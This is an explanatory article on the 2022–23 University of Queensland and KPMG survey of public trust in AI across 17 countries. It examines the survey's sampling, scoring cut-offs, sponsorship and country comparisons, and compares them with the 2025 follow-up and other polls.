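# Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study (2023), the 17-country survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG

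## How the survey was carried out

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study* is a survey of what people in 17 countries think of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at the University of Queensland, in Australia, ran it with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They questioned 17,193 adults online in September and October 2022 and published the results in February 2023.

In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) found that 61% of people were wary of trusting AI, meaning they were either ambivalent or unwilling to trust it, and that 71% thought AI needed regulation. People had the most confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and govern AI in the public interest. Confidence in these institutions and in defence organisations ranged from 76% to 82%.

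How to read those numbers depends heavily on what respondents took "AI" to mean. They had something more specific in mind than the headlines suggest, and it was almost certainly not a chatbot.

### Who ran it and who paid

Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey, Caitlin Curtis, Javad Pool and Ali Akbari wrote the report. The first four were University of Queensland researchers, and Gillespie, a professor of management, held the university's KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. On its project web page, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the university says its own team designed, conducted, analysed and reported the research. The same page lists Akbari among the KPMG advisors, so one author appears to have come from the sponsor.

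Funding for the survey came from an Australian Government Research Support Package grant to the university's AI Collaboratory and from the grant that funds Gillespie's KPMG chair.

Accounts of who led the study differ slightly. On its web page *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), KPMG wrote that KPMG Australia "led" the study, but further down it credited the Queensland team with all four stages of the work. The second account matches the university's and is probably correct.

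KPMG also sells services for making AI, and organisations generally, more trustworthy. Its international arm's version of the findings ends with a page of KPMG services, including "KPMG Trusted", and lists a "Global Trusted AI Leader" among its contacts. The partnership aimed from the start to help organisations restore and strengthen trust. The University of Queensland's article *Trust issues* (2021) describes a plan to do this by combining KPMG's business expertise with the university's research on organisational trust.

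KPMG's commercial interest bears most directly on the advice that accompanied the survey. In the University of Queensland's launch announcement, *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (2023), KPMG partner James Mabbott recommended that organisations monitor the accuracy of their AI, adopt codes of conduct and obtain independent ethics reviews and certifications. These may well be good ideas, but they are close to the services a firm like KPMG sells, so findings about how much such measures would raise trust deserve somewhat more scrutiny than, say, the age breakdown. None of this is evidence that KPMG bent the results, and leaving the analysis to the university is some protection against that.

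Before the 2023 study, Gillespie and KPMG surveyed Australians in 2020, then added the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada for a five-country study of more than 6,000 people. The University of Queensland measures changes in all five countries from 2020, but the foreword to KPMG International's edition dates the expansion to 2021, probably because the five-country report came out that year. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* describes the 17-country study as the third in the series, which counts the Australian survey separately. The other 12 countries have no earlier results for comparison.

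### The 17 countries

The researchers chose countries to represent all nine of the world regions they used. Within those regions, they looked for countries that led in AI activity and readiness, relying mainly on the 2021 Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights of how prepared governments are to use AI. They also wanted a range of scores on the Responsible AI Index, a sub-index of the same ranking.

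That produced this list:

- Europe: Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom
- Asia: China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- North America: Canada and the United States
- One country each from elsewhere: Australia, Brazil, Israel and South Africa

Gillespie and colleagues often group Brazil, India, China and South Africa in their results as the "BICS" countries. The label adapts BRICS, the usual acronym for five major emerging economies, dropping the R because Russia was not in the sample. They explain the acronym in a footnote but give no reason there for leaving Russia out of the survey.

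Choosing regional leaders makes sense for a study aimed at governments and companies already deploying AI, but it means that "global" in the title should be read loosely. Brazil is the only Latin American country in the survey and South Africa the only African one, and each was chosen partly because it was ahead of its neighbours in AI. Each country had between 1,001 and 1,021 respondents, so in a simple pooled percentage Estonia, with a little over a million inhabitants, counts for as much as India, with well over a billion. The 61% is therefore best understood as the figure for a typical country on this list, not as an estimate for the world's population.

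### The people who answered

Respondents came from research panels, which are standing pools of people willing to take surveys. The survey company Qualtrics sourced the panels, and panel members were invited to complete the questionnaire online. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on gender, age and region within the country.

Of the whole sample, 50% were women, 49% men and 1% non-binary or another gender identity. Ages ranged from 18 to 91, with a mean of 44. At the time, 67% had a job and another 23% had worked before. University-educated people made up 49% of the sample. The researchers did not match the sample to the population on education, and in some countries the gap in education between the two could be large.

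For a random sample of 1,000 people, the conventional 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points in either direction. This is a reasonable first guide to the national figures, but the formula assumes that everyone in the country had a known chance of selection. Online panels include only volunteers with internet access. Matching on age or region can't fully correct for this if people who join panels feel differently about technology from others of the same age and region. They plausibly do, and a survey about AI would then probably overstate how comfortable people are with it.

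People could answer in a native language of their country or in English. Professionals translated the English questionnaire into each language, and different translators then translated it back into English. Comparing the two English versions, a standard procedure known as back-translation, shows where the meaning has shifted. It is less helpful for detecting differences in how people use rating scales, since two people can understand a question identically and still differ in how readily they choose the highest rating.

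### What they read and what they answered

The questionnaire began with questions about whether respondents had heard of AI, how well they understood it, and whether they thought various common applications used it. These questions came first because the rest of the questionnaire would have given away the answers. While 82% had heard of AI, about half said they didn't understand it or know when and how it was used. For example, 87% of respondents used social media, but 45% did not know that it involves AI.

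The researchers supplied a definition only at this point, taking it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It defines AI as computer systems that do work that would normally take a human mind, such as carrying out tasks or making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Humans set the objectives, but the systems work without explicit human instructions.

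Next came the most important step in the design. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of five use cases and answered the questions about trust, attitudes and governance with that case in mind:

- healthcare AI, which informs decisions about diagnosing and treating patients
- security AI, which informs decisions about public safety and security
- human resources AI, which informs decisions about hiring and promotion
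- recommender AI, which tailors services to consumers, for example by choosing news items or products to show them
- AI in general

Before answering, people read a description of their use case's purpose, what it does and how it works. Gillespie and colleagues chose the four specific applications because they were spreading quickly and likely to affect many people.

Because respondents were randomly assigned to an application, those who answered about healthcare should resemble those who answered about hiring in every respect except the description they read. A difference in trust between the two groups can therefore be attributed to the application. If people had chosen their own topic, enthusiasts might have chosen one and sceptics another.

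The random split also affects how the headline numbers should be read. If it was roughly even, only about one person in five answered about AI in general, and the rest answered about a specific use. The finding that "61% are wary of trusting AI" therefore combines views on AI in general with views on medical, security, hiring and recommender systems. Healthcare was the most trusted use and human resources the least, so a survey with two medical cases and no hiring case would presumably have found less wariness in the same public. The split also divides each country's 1,000 respondents into groups of about 200, for which the conventional margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 3 for the full national sample. Comparisons between use cases are reliable across the full sample, with around 3,400 people in each group, but much less so within one country, such as between Finnish views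 of security AI and healthcare AI.

The questions measured three attitudes that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. In research on organisations, Gillespie's field, trust usually means a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone because one expects them to act well. The study applies this definition to software, so a person trusts an AI system to the extent that they are willing to depend on it.

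The main measure, *willingness to trust*, is a respondent's average answer to eight questions on a seven-point scale. The questions cover reliance, such as how willing the person would be to rely on the system's output, and data, such as how willing they would be to share information about themselves with it. The study classes respondents as willing, ambivalent or unwilling based on this average.

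The questions on *perceived trustworthiness* covered people's beliefs about whether the system would produce accurate and reliable output, provide a helpful service, be safe, secure and fair, and uphold privacy rights. Someone can score high on one of the two measures and low on the other. For example, they might consider a diagnostic system highly accurate and still refuse to share their medical records, or think poorly of a shopping recommender and follow its suggestions anyway because little is at stake.

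The third attitude is *acceptance*. The survey measured it with three questions, answered on a five-point scale, about how far the person accepts, approves of and embraces the use of AI. This can include uses that don't affect the respondent personally. For example, a retired person can still approve or disapprove of hiring software.

All three are attitudes that people reported towards a system they had just read about, not records of behaviour. The knowledge questions suggest that this difference matters. According to the University of Queensland, 68% of people said they used common AI applications, but 41% were unaware that AI was a key part of them. Some respondents could therefore have said they were unwilling to rely on recommender AI while regularly using social media feeds sorted by AI.

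The researchers looked for differences between countries, use cases and demographic groups, and reported those that were both statistically significant and "meaningful". The second condition is sensible because, with 17,000 respondents, a gap of a couple of percentage points between two large groups can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

### Before ChatGPT

The survey closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so respondents could not have used the chatbot before answering. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request, was not among the five use cases. The OECD definition that respondents read refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, but not to writing or drawing. Respondents assigned to "AI in general" could have had any kind of AI in mind, but little in the questionnaire would have led them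 to think of a chatbot.

The report came out in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT. The University of Queensland stated in its launch announcement that the study pre-dated ChatGPT's commercial release. The researchers did not ask people whether they were wary of chatbots, though a reader who saw only the headline figures could think that 61% said they were.

In July 2023 KPMG International reissued the findings as a shorter global summary, with a companion volume of country results. This added to the risk of confusion, because the data were the same answers from September and October 2022. The foreword calls 2023 "the tipping point for AI" and cites the rapid rise of generative AI as a reason the research matters. The subtitle refers to "shifting public perceptions of AI", but only the five countries from the earlier study could show any change over time. There are also small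 discrepancies in the figures. For example, KPMG's web page for the reissue gives the share of people who want to know more about AI as 85%, while the document itself and the university both give 82%.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025) used the same 17,193 responses from 2022, by then more than two years old, in *Trust in AI*, a book chapter on what helps people trust AI in business. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, covers attitudes formed after ChatGPT's release and widens the survey to 47 countries.

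## How much people said they trusted AI, and how that changed

In the 2022 survey, 39% of people were willing to trust AI, 32% were ambivalent and 29% were unwilling. The study combined the last two groups to report that 61% were wary. It could just as accurately have combined the first two and reported that 71% were willing or ambivalent, which would have given a very different impression.

There is a reasonable case for counting neutral respondents as wary. Trust in this study means a willingness to depend on AI, which a person who is neither willing nor unwilling doesn't have. A hospital planning to introduce a diagnostic system would want to know how many patients it still had to win over. But "wary" usually implies suspicion, which neutral respondents had not expressed.

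### How eight answers became one label

The researchers averaged each person's eight trust answers, which ran from completely unwilling (1) to completely willing (7). They classed people with an average from 3.50 to 4.50 as ambivalent, and only those above 4.50 as willing to trust AI (2023 report, Appendix 1).

Someone who answers "somewhat willing" (5) to four questions and "neither willing nor unwilling" (4) to the other four averages exactly 4.50 and counts as wary, despite giving no negative answers. Changing one of the neutral answers to "somewhat willing" would raise the average to about 4.63 and move them into the trusting group.

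The middle band also includes people whose own views are strong but conflicting. A patient who would rely on a diagnostic system but refuse to share their records with it could average 4, the same as someone with no opinion. The 32% therefore includes mildly positive, mildly negative, undecided and conflicted people, in unknown proportions.

The researchers treated the middle band inconsistently. They counted people in it as not trusting or accepting AI, but as expecting its benefits and being concerned about its risks. The 85% of people reported as expecting benefits combines groups of 49% and 36% with moderate or high expectations. The 73% concerned about risks likewise combines 44% and 29%. Without the moderate answers, both figures would have been below half. The figures for confidence in institutions also include moderate answers.

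Gillespie and colleagues reported acceptance of AI in two ways. A chart in the 2023 report shows that 23% of Australians had high acceptance of AI. In KPMG's companion volume of country results, they wrote that 55% of Australians accept AI, because they also counted moderate acceptance. Since 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI, a journalist could use the 23% figure to write that Australians trust AI more than they accept it, or the 55% figure to write the opposite.

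In their 2025 follow-up, Gillespie and colleagues began counting moderate acceptance of AI as acceptance, but still did not count middle answers about trust as trust. They reported that 54% of people were wary of trusting AI and that 72% accepted its use (33% highly and 39% moderately). The contrast between wariness and acceptance is one of that report's main themes, and at least some of it comes from this difference in counting.

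Shorter summaries can leave out the people who were ambivalent about trusting AI. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne's media release for the 2025 survey, described more than half of people as unwilling to trust AI, but the survey found that 35% were unwilling and 19% were ambivalent.

### Seeing AI as trustworthy without trusting it

In 2022, 63% of people saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 39% were willing to trust them. The researchers attribute this gap to risk. Relying on a system or giving it personal data leaves a person exposed if something goes wrong, while just believing that it works well does not.

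In the 2025 data, people who thought better of AI were usually more willing to depend on it. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the two attitudes, where 1 would be a perfect match. But people's willingness to depend on AI was lower than their opinion of it.

The overall rating of perceived trustworthiness also combines different beliefs, so a high rating can come mainly from people thinking AI is competent. In 2025, 65% agreed that AI systems were technically capable, for example that they gave accurate output, but only 52% agreed that they were safe and ethical.

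The cut-off probably makes the gap look larger than it is. In 2022, willingness to trust averaged about 4.1 out of 7, and trustworthiness about 4.8. The line between ambivalent and positive is 4.50, which falls between those averages, so a difference of 0.7 points is enough to put many people's two scores on opposite sides of it. A lower cut-off would probably bring the percentages closer together.

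### Trust by use case and at work

Trust varied with what the AI was used for. In 2022, 44% of people were willing to trust healthcare AI, 40% security AI, 39% AI in general, 36% recommender AI and 34% human resources AI. The headline figure of 39% is the average of these five. With groups this large, the 10-point gap between healthcare and human resources is far too large to be due to chance, but the one-point gap between security AI and AI in general could easily be.

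Healthcare came first again in the 2025 survey, in 42 of 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues attribute this to the direct benefit of better diagnosis and to people's trust in medical professionals. The second reason implies that some of the trust people express in a medical AI system is trust in the doctor using it. In the same survey, 57% were willing to share information with such a system, but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. This may be because patients are used to giving doctors their medical details.

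The 2022 survey also asked working people about AI in their jobs, and 48% were willing to trust it. *A survey of over 17,000 people...*, an article on these results by Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, rounded this to one in two employees. The 48% figure is higher than the 34% for human resources AI, although both concern the workplace. A likely reason is that employees use most workplace AI as a tool, whereas hiring and promotion software is used to judge them. People without jobs also answered the question about human resources AI, so the two groups of respondents differ.

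People generally preferred that managers make decisions with some AI involvement rather than none, provided that humans kept at least an equal say. This fits the other results fairly well, since someone can be unwilling to depend on a system and still want a manager to consult it.

### Hopes and worries together

Most people who expected benefits from AI were also concerned about its risks. The survey found that 85% expected benefits and 73% were concerned about risks, so at least 58% held both views. When asked to weigh the two, 50% said the benefits outweighed the risks.

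Feelings about AI also overlapped. In Germany, 72% of respondents felt optimistic about AI and 57% felt worried, so at least 29% felt both. Even in China, where 95% were optimistic, 45% were worried. These percentages include people who felt an emotion only "moderately", so not everyone counted as worried was very worried.

### The rise from 2020 to 2022

In the five western countries with earlier results, the share of people willing to trust AI in general rose from 28% in 2020 to 36% in 2022.

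That 36% comes only from people assigned to questions about AI in general, probably about 1,000 across the five countries, which gives a conventional margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The 8-point increase is probably too large to be due to sampling error alone. Even after the increase, nearly two-thirds of people in these countries were ambivalent about trusting AI or unwilling to.

### The 2025 survey and its 46%

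Gillespie and Lockey ran the next survey from the University of Melbourne, again with KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They dropped the security and recommender use cases and added generative AI, keeping healthcare, human resources and AI in general. Their definition of AI now listed "content" among the things a system can produce.

In this survey, 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The 2022 figure was 39%, but the two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that trust rose.

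The different mix of countries explains very little of the change in trust between the 2023 and 2025 reports. Emerging economies grew from 4 of 17 countries to 17 of 47, and people in them were much more willing to trust AI than people in advanced economies (57% against 39%). But in the 2025 results for the original 17 countries alone, the average share willing to trust AI is still roughly 45%.

A change in scoring better explains the rise in the share of people classed as willing to trust AI. Across those 17 countries, that share rose by about 6 points, while the average trust score fell slightly, from 4.1 to 4.0. In Finland, the share rose from 16% to 25%, yet people's average willingness to rely on AI was 3.4 in both surveys, and their rating of its trustworthiness fell.

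The ambivalent group also shrank from 32% to 19%, while the willing and unwilling groups both grew. A narrower middle band would have this effect. Opinion could have polarised instead, and the new countries may have contributed, but neither would easily explain Finland's results.

The questionnaire also went from eight trust questions to seven, which would affect the results slightly even with the old cut-offs. Someone who answered "somewhat willing" to four of the seven questions and "neither" to the other three would average 4.57 and count as willing, whereas an even split between those answers across eight questions counted as wary. The methods appendix to the 2025 report does not give the cut-offs, so the size of the scoring effect is uncertain, but the 46% and the 39% should not appear on the same trend line either way.

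### What happened in the same 17 countries

To compare the two surveys more fairly, Gillespie and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the original 17 countries, the three use cases that appeared in both surveys, and questions that were the same or substantively similar. The recalculated scores showed that trust had fallen and worry had grown.

| Attitude in the 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 | Average score, 2022 | Average score, 2024 |
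|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% | 4.3 out of 7 | 4.0 out of 7 |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% | 4.8 out of 7 | 4.6 out of 7 |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% | 2.6 out of 5 | 3.0 out of 5 |

The three use cases in this comparison also averaged 39% in the 2023 report, so the 52% in the first row must come from different questions, different scoring, or both, and is not a correction of the 39%. The fall from 52% to 43% is best read as a fall in willingness to rely on AI's output. The figure for trustworthiness matches the 63% published in 2023, so its decline is easier to interpret.

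Average scores fell modestly, by 0.3 points for reliance and 0.2 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, but the declines were widespread. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries and perceived trustworthiness in 13, while worry rose in 15. These counts include any statistically significant change, however small, whereas differences between groups had to reach a minimum size to be reported. The counts are therefore a better guide to how consistent the shift was than to how large it was.

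The increase in worry is the strongest of the three results. It rose 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which is larger, relative to the scale, than either fall in trust. This uses the 2022 average of 2.6 from the appendix of the 2025 report. The report's main text gives 2.4, which would make the rise 0.6 points, but the appendix is almost certainly right, since the 17 country scores listed there average 2.6.

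People in 11 of the 17 countries also became less excited about AI. The largest drop was in France, where the share who felt excited fell from 58% to 35%. In Brazil, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. Employees' average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3, though the share using it rose from 54% to 67%.

This decline included all five countries where trust had risen between 2020 and 2022. Their average willingness to rely on AI fell by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in the United States to 0.6 in Germany. The earlier rise was in trust in AI in general, assessed with the full trust measure, so it isn't possible to tell whether the later fall cancelled it out.

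Each survey used a fresh sample, so these figures don't show whether individuals changed their minds. The survey company supplying the panels also changed, from Qualtrics in 2022 to Dynata in 2024. The researchers matched both samples to the population in the same way, but panels can differ in how their members feel about technology. This could account for some of the change, though it is a less natural explanation for trust falling while worry rose in so many countries.

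### Why trust might have fallen

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that as people use AI more, they become more aware of its limitations, such as the false statements chatbots sometimes make, and rely on it more cautiously. This is plausible, but their data give it limited support.

Trust did not fall most in the countries where AI use grew most, which suggests that greater use was not the main cause. The share of Japanese employees using AI at work rose only from 49% to 51%, yet Japan had the largest fall in average willingness to rely on AI, at 0.7 points. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66%, and willingness fell by only 0.3 points. However, use at work is an incomplete measure of exposure, and 17 countries are too few to rule out greater use as the main cause.

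People did not report understanding AI any better in 2024, with average self-reported knowledge at 2.6 out of 5 in both surveys. In the 2025 survey, people who trusted AI more tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48. This may only mean that trusting people are readier to use AI, but it does not suggest that regular users are more sceptical.

People may also have had different technology in mind in the two surveys. The comparison leaves out the generative AI use case, but someone asked about "AI in general" in late 2024 could well have thought of ChatGPT, which had not been released at the time of the 2022 survey. The descriptions of healthcare and hiring AI make this less likely for those two uses. Separate trends for them would help settle the question, but the 2025 report combines them with AI in general.

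## How the 17 countries compare

In India, 75% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 16% in Finland. This 59-point gap is much larger than the 10-point gap between the most and least trusted uses of AI.

| Country | Willing to trust AI, 2022 |
|---|---|
| India | 75% |
| China | 67% |
| South Africa | 57% |
| Brazil | 56% |
| Singapore | 45% |
| United States | 40% |
| Germany | 35% |
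| Australia | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 34% |
| Israel | 34% |
| Canada | 32% |
| France | 31% |
| South Korea | 31% |
| Netherlands | 29% |
| Estonia | 26% |
| Japan | 23% |
| Finland | 16% |

Average scores are closer together than these percentages suggest. The overall average was about 4.1 out of 7, and even Finland averaged 3.4. The percentages count only people above the cut-off of 4.50, so countries with similar averages can rank far apart.

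The United States and South Korea both averaged 4.0, but 40% of Americans were willing to trust AI, compared with 31% of South Koreans. By that percentage, the United States ranks sixth and South Korea joint twelfth. American opinion was presumably more spread out, with more clearly positive answers offset by negative ones, while more South Koreans answered near the midpoint.

With about 1,000 respondents in each country, the conventional margin of error for a difference between two countries is about 4 percentage points. Seven countries, from Germany at 35% to France and South Korea at 31%, are within 4 points of each other, and another sample could easily have put them in a different order. The top and bottom of the ranking are more certain, since Brazil, the lowest of the four BICS countries, is 11 points ahead of Singapore, and Finland is 7 points behind Japan.

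The global figure of 39% is the unweighted average of the 17 countries' percentages. The BICS countries average 64% and the other 13 about 32%, so 39% doesn't describe either group well, and it would have been higher if the survey had included more emerging economies. India and China have more than two-thirds of the people in these countries, so weighting the results by population would raise the figure to a little over 60%, and the headline could have been that most people trust AI. But that figure would depend mainly on the Indian and Chinese samples, which were very unrepresentative of their populations.

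### Who was in the national samples

University graduates made up 89% of the Indian respondents and 77% of the Chinese ones, far more than their share of adults in either country. In Israel, people over 55 were underrepresented, at 8% of the sample instead of 31%.

The imbalance in the Israeli sample probably made Israel look more trusting than it is. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a 25-country survey carried out in the first half of 2025 by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Across the 25 countries, people with less education were generally more concerned about AI, so having too many graduates in the sample probably also raised the measured level of trust.

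The 2023 report controlled statistically for age and education, which means comparing people who are similar in both, and the gap in trust between the BICS countries and the rest remained. Among people without a degree, average trust was 4.8 in the BICS countries and 3.8 elsewhere. One point is a large difference on this scale, so the surplus of graduates can't fully explain the gap.

These controls don't correct for who joins online panels. An Indian without a degree who regularly answers online questionnaires is probably not typical of Indians without degrees. The samples also included few people without degrees, only about 110 in India and 230 in China.

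Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that they knew much less about AI. Only 14% had heard or read a lot about it and another 32% had heard a little, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. About a quarter gave no answer when asked whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. Some of these people might have been willing to trust an AI system once someone described it to them, but an online survey would reach few of them. The 75% is best read as a result for educated Indians who are online, a very large group, rather than for the whole country.

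### Differences in how people answer

Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. If this is more common in one country than another, their attitudes can appear to differ when they don't. The eight trust questions asked how willing people were to do something rather than whether they agreed with a statement, which should have reduced the problem. But higher numbers meant greater willingness on all eight, so someone who tends to choose high numbers would still have scored high on trust.

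One way to check for acquiescence is to look at negative attitudes. If Chinese respondents had just preferred high answers, they should have reported a lot of fear as well as a lot of trust. In the survey, 36% of Chinese respondents were fearful of AI, compared with 49% of Australians and 68% of the French. Brazilians were as fearful as Australians, but 82% of Brazilians were optimistic, compared with 51% of Australians. Acquiescence may have added to the gap in trust, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

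People also differ in how readily they choose the middle of a scale. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students*, found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than North Americans did, though the differences were small. This could help explain why South Korea and the United States had the same average but different percentages. In the Pew survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, the two highest figures among the 25 countries. The American figure was 38%. Many South Koreans and Japanese may have mixed feelings, but a single question can't distinguish mixed feelings from a habit of choosing the middle.

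Trust may not mean exactly the same thing in every country either. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 1,156 articles that measured trust in AI, concluded that Western and Global Northern perspectives had shaped the field. Questions from this tradition could measure something slightly different elsewhere. For example, willingness to share data with an AI system might reflect trust in one country and a lack of alternatives in another.

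### Why people in emerging economies might trust AI more

Gillespie and colleagues attribute the higher trust in the BICS countries to greater perceived benefits, more confidence in existing safeguards and more familiarity with AI.

In China, 81% of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, as did 71% in Brazil. In Australia, Canada, Estonia, Finland, France and Germany, the share was between 40% and 44%. Chinese respondents were about three times as likely as Finns to consider current safeguards sufficient.

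But these are all attitudes to the same technology. Someone who likes AI will probably rate its benefits highly, think it safe enough and be willing to rely on it, so the first two explanations partly restate the finding. They don't explain why people in these countries liked AI more.

Familiarity with AI is closer to an independent cause of trust, but the evidence is mixed. In China, 82% of respondents said they understood AI. Understanding was lower in Brazil than in the other BICS countries, with 53% of respondents reporting a low understanding, yet more than half of Brazilians were willing to trust AI. Brazil also had the highest use of common applications that contain AI (82%), so using AI may matter more than understanding it.

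The team's 2025 survey found a similar pattern across 17 emerging economies, so the 2022 result is less likely to be peculiar to the four BICS countries. The University of Melbourne reported that 64% of people in emerging economies considered themselves AI-literate and 50% had received some training, compared with 46% and 32% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to report benefits from AI (82% against 65%). Gillespie attributed their greater trust to the opportunities AI offers them and its growing role in economic development.

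In Pew's survey, by contrast, Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard much more about AI. The correlation between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI was 0.81. In Japan, which was second from bottom for trust in 2022, that share was 53%. People can hear about AI without understanding it, and they may overrate their own understanding. Still, the simplest explanation for the difference between the two surveys is that online panels in poorer countries contain unusually well-informed people. Familiarity might then explain trust in AI among those panel members, but not among their countries' populations as a whole.

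Gillespie's economic explanation has some outside support. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers its 30-country survey, links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. People who expect their country to prosper may find it easier to imagine that a new technology will leave them better off.

Singapore is harder to explain this way because it is one of the world's richest countries, yet it had the highest trust outside the BICS group. Trust in institutions may be a better explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes an international comparison in which support for AI was highest in India (84.5%), Singapore (82.7%) and Taiwan (80.1%), and lowest in France (43.4%). The reviewers connect high support with trust in institutions and optimism about technology,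 and low support with distrust, economic insecurity and ethical concerns. People who expect their institutions to control a technology competently have less reason to worry about depending on it, whatever their income.

### Finland

Finns were well informed about AI but trusted it less than people in any other country surveyed. In Finland, 57% said they understood AI, more than in other Western countries, and 68% knew that common applications use it, a share that only China and Singapore exceeded. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Finland's early AI strategy and investment in public education may explain why Finns differ from other Europeans. This would account for their knowledge, but their low trust does not fit the expectation that education will raise trust.

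Finns' acceptance of AI, at 63%, was higher than Australians' or Canadians', and more Finns felt optimistic about it than worried. The French were about twice as fearful as the Finns but also about twice as likely to trust AI, so fear is unlikely to explain the Finns' lower trust.

Part of the reason may be that the trust questions also covered sharing personal data. Among Finns, 91% were worried about cybersecurity, and only 25% thought existing safeguards were sufficient. However, the French and Canadians had almost as little faith in safeguards, and the share of them who trusted AI was about twice as high.

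Translation could also partly explain Finland's results. Estonia similarly combined low trust (26%) with high acceptance (73%) and little fear or worry (33–34%), and Finnish and Estonian are closely related languages. If the words for "willing" in the two questionnaires were closer in meaning to "eager", people who would happily go along with AI might have given lower answers. This is speculative, and the two countries have other things in common, including highly digital public services. Comparing Finnish speakers with Finland's Swedish speakers could test the translation explanation, but a national sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 Swedish speakers.

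### Country patterns in other surveys

Ipsos's polling broadly agrees with the 2022 ranking. Ipsos's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the company's 2026 AI Monitor, in which people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous about it. In Ipsos's *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries surveyed.

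Trust varied widely among the Asian countries in the 2022 survey, which included the two most trusting countries overall, India and China, and the second least trusting, Japan. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic about AI, but the figure it highlights is that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years. People who expect to lose their jobs could agree with that, so the figure doesn't by itself show that respondents welcome AI.

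Ipsos also conducts its AI Monitor largely online, so its agreement with the 2022 survey could partly come from reaching the same kinds of people. Pew's survey is a more independent check, because it used nationally representative samples and interviewed most people by phone or face to face. Its results look quite different from those of the 2022 survey. In Brazil, 48% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, nearly as many as in the United States (50%). In South Korea, which was in the lower half of the 2022 ranking, only 16% were, the lowest share of all 25 countries. India's 19% and South Africa's 30% fit the earlier pattern better, but Germany (29%) and Japan (28%) were no more concerned than South Africa. Across the 13 countries in both surveys, the correlation between trust in 2022 and concern in 2025 is only about −0.1. It would be near −1 if countries with more trust consistently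 had less concern.

Part of this disagreement must come from the questions. Pew asked how people felt about AI spreading through daily life, and someone can dislike that prospect while being willing to rely on a particular medical system. Opinion also had more than two years to change between the surveys, and in Brazil it did. The 2022 survey's own follow-up found that far fewer people there thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But if emerging economies as a group were as enthusiastic about AI as the 2022 ranking suggests, Pew's results would probably show more of it. The gap between emerging and advanced economies is probably real among people who join online panels, but may well be much smaller among everyone else. Pew's survey didn't include China or Finland, which ranked second and last in 2022, so it can't test those two results.

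## Who was trusted to develop and govern AI, and whether people wanted it regulated

In 2022, respondents rated their confidence in six bodies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests, and separately their confidence in them to govern it. They could choose no, low, moderate, high or complete confidence.

### Confidence in each body

Universities came first for developing AI, but only just.

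| Body | High or complete confidence in it to develop AI, 2022 |
|---|---|
| National universities | 50% |
| Defence forces | 49% |
| International research organisations | 46% |
| Technology companies | 38% |
| Government | 33% |
| Commercial organisations | 28% |

Equal shares of people, 47%, had more than moderate confidence in universities and in defence forces to govern AI. The often-quoted 82% for universities includes people with moderate confidence, who make up about two-fifths of that group. As with the trust scores, some people who chose the middle answer may have no real opinion. Universities' lead over governments and companies is large enough to be real, but their lead over defence forces is too small to matter.

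The high rating for defence forces suggests that people were rating institutions in general rather than their work on AI. Few respondents can have known much about how their country's armed forces use AI, and armies don't usually regulate hospital or hiring software. The survey data directly support this reading for governments. People's general trust in their government correlated at 0.80 to 0.82 with their confidence in its handling of AI, so the two are nearly the same opinion. A government with a good AI policy and a poor reputation would probably still score badly. In Brazil, 70% had at least moderate confidence in the government, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they collected the data before the government changed following the 2022 election. The figure could have been different a few months later even if AI policy had stayed the same.

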